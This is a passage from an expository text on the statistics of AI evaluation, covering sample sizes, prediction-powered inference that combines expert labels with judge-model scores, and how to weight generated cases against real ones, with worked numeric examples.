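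To estimate a proportion *p* to within five percentage points, a developer needs about 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/0.05² cases. The most it can require is 385, when *p* is 50%. If the developer can be confident that *p* is near 90%, 139 are enough. Gheyi and colleagues used this formula to decide how many snippets to give Gemini 3.6 Flash. They needed only 357 because they were sampling from a fixed set of 5,000, and each snippet tested leaves fewer untested.

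These numbers include only the cases used to compute the score, which for recall are the cases that contain an error. Lin and colleagues' experts read 1,161 peer reviews to find 20 with false statements, so at that rate they would have to read about 22,000 to find 385.

All these intervals assume that the real cases are a random sample. Gheyi and colleagues took their five natural faults from bugs that earlier papers had reported, so the range of 28% to 99% accounts for the small number of faults but not for any difference between published bugs and ordinary ones.

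### Combining a few trusted labels with many cheap ones

Sometimes real cases are plentiful and only the correct answers are scarce. A company may have thousands of recorded conversations between its customers and an AI agent, but can afford to have experts score only 100 of them. A language model could score all of them cheaply, though perhaps not accurately. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to combine the two sets of scores. The estimate is the model's average score on the conversations the experts didn't score, plus the average of the expert score minus the model's score on the 100 they did.

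In an invented example, a judge model rates an agent successful in 90% of 2,000 conversations and in 90 of another 100 chosen at random. Experts assess the same 100 and find that eight of the approved conversations failed and two of the rejected ones succeeded. The average difference between the experts' ratings and the judge's is (2 − 8)/100, or −6 points, so the estimated success rate is 90% − 6 points = 84%.

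The 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 × √(*s*²/*n* + *t*²/*N*),

where *s*² is the variance of the differences on the *n* conversations that the experts assessed, and *t*² is the variance of the judge's scores on the *N* others. That gives 84% ± 6.2 points. The experts' 100 assessments alone would have given 84% ± 7.2. To reach 6.2 points without the judge, the experts would have had to assess about 133 conversations.

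The method remains valid no matter how poor the judge is, because it uses the experts' sample to measure and remove the judge's bias. But a poor judge can make the interval wider. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by multiplying the judge's scores by a weight that makes the interval as narrow as possible. With a weight of zero, the judge has no influence. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight. In the example, the best weight is about 0.68, which makes the 100 assessments worth about 148. Hou and Wang describe a comparison on survey data in which the method without this weight did worse than the human answers alone, while the weighted version gained about 14% in one case.

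Dorner and colleagues prove that, however many of the judge's scores are added, the trusted sample can be worth at most 1/(1 − *ρ*²) times its size, where *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's scores and the trusted ones. The correlation in the example is 0.58, so the 100 assessments could be worth no more than about 151, even with a million more conversations. When the judge is no more accurate at judging than the evaluated model is at its task, the limit is a factor of two. In their experiments on MMLU and on a set of chatbot questions, the factor exceeded two only when leading models judged a much weaker one. A developer testing a new model that may be better than any available judge should therefore expect to need at least half as many expert labels as without a judge.

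*AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to five programs that classify photographs, using each program's own confidence as the automatic score. The resulting estimates were as precise as those from about 50% more human labels used alone. The photographs were real, and the "synthetic data" in the paper's subtitle refers only to the labels.

Angelopoulos and colleagues' basic method requires the cases with and without trusted scores to come from the same source, so it can't fully correct a benchmark of generated cases using trusted scores from real ones. Suppose the 2,000 conversations in the example had been generated and only the 100 with trusted scores were real. The correction would remove the judge's bias on real conversations, but the estimate would still be wrong by the difference between the judge's average scores on generated and real ones.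 If the judge approved 97% of the generated conversations, the estimate would be 91% instead of 84%. *PERRY* (2025) also notes that a different method is needed when both the cases and their outcomes are generated.

The method is also of little use for the C benchmark, where a compiler provides trusted labels with almost no effort but natural faults are hard to find.

### Adding generated cases to real ones

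Simply averaging the real and generated scores is risky. In Hou and Wang's example, the real sample gives an unbiased estimate with a standard error of five points, while the generated sample has a standard error of one point but is biased by ten. The usual rule, weighting each estimate by its precision, would give the generated sample 96% of the weight and produce a typical error of nearly ten points. The best weight is about 20%, which reduces the typical error only to 4.5 points, from 5.0 with the real sample alone. To find that weight, the developer would have to know the size of the bias.

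Newer methods use the real cases to estimate how far to rely on the generated ones. Byun, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data*, combine real survey-like data with wholly generated samples, and report large gains when the errors in one help to predict the errors in the other. Bashari, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *General Synthetic-Powered Inference*, present a procedure that uses generated data when their quality is good and falls back on the real data when it is poor. It keeps the error rate below a limit that the user sets, however good or bad the generated data are. Their tests included comparisons of reasoning models on difficult mathematics problems. If the generated instances are useless, the developer is left with roughly the precision of the real sample, so the size of that sample still matters.
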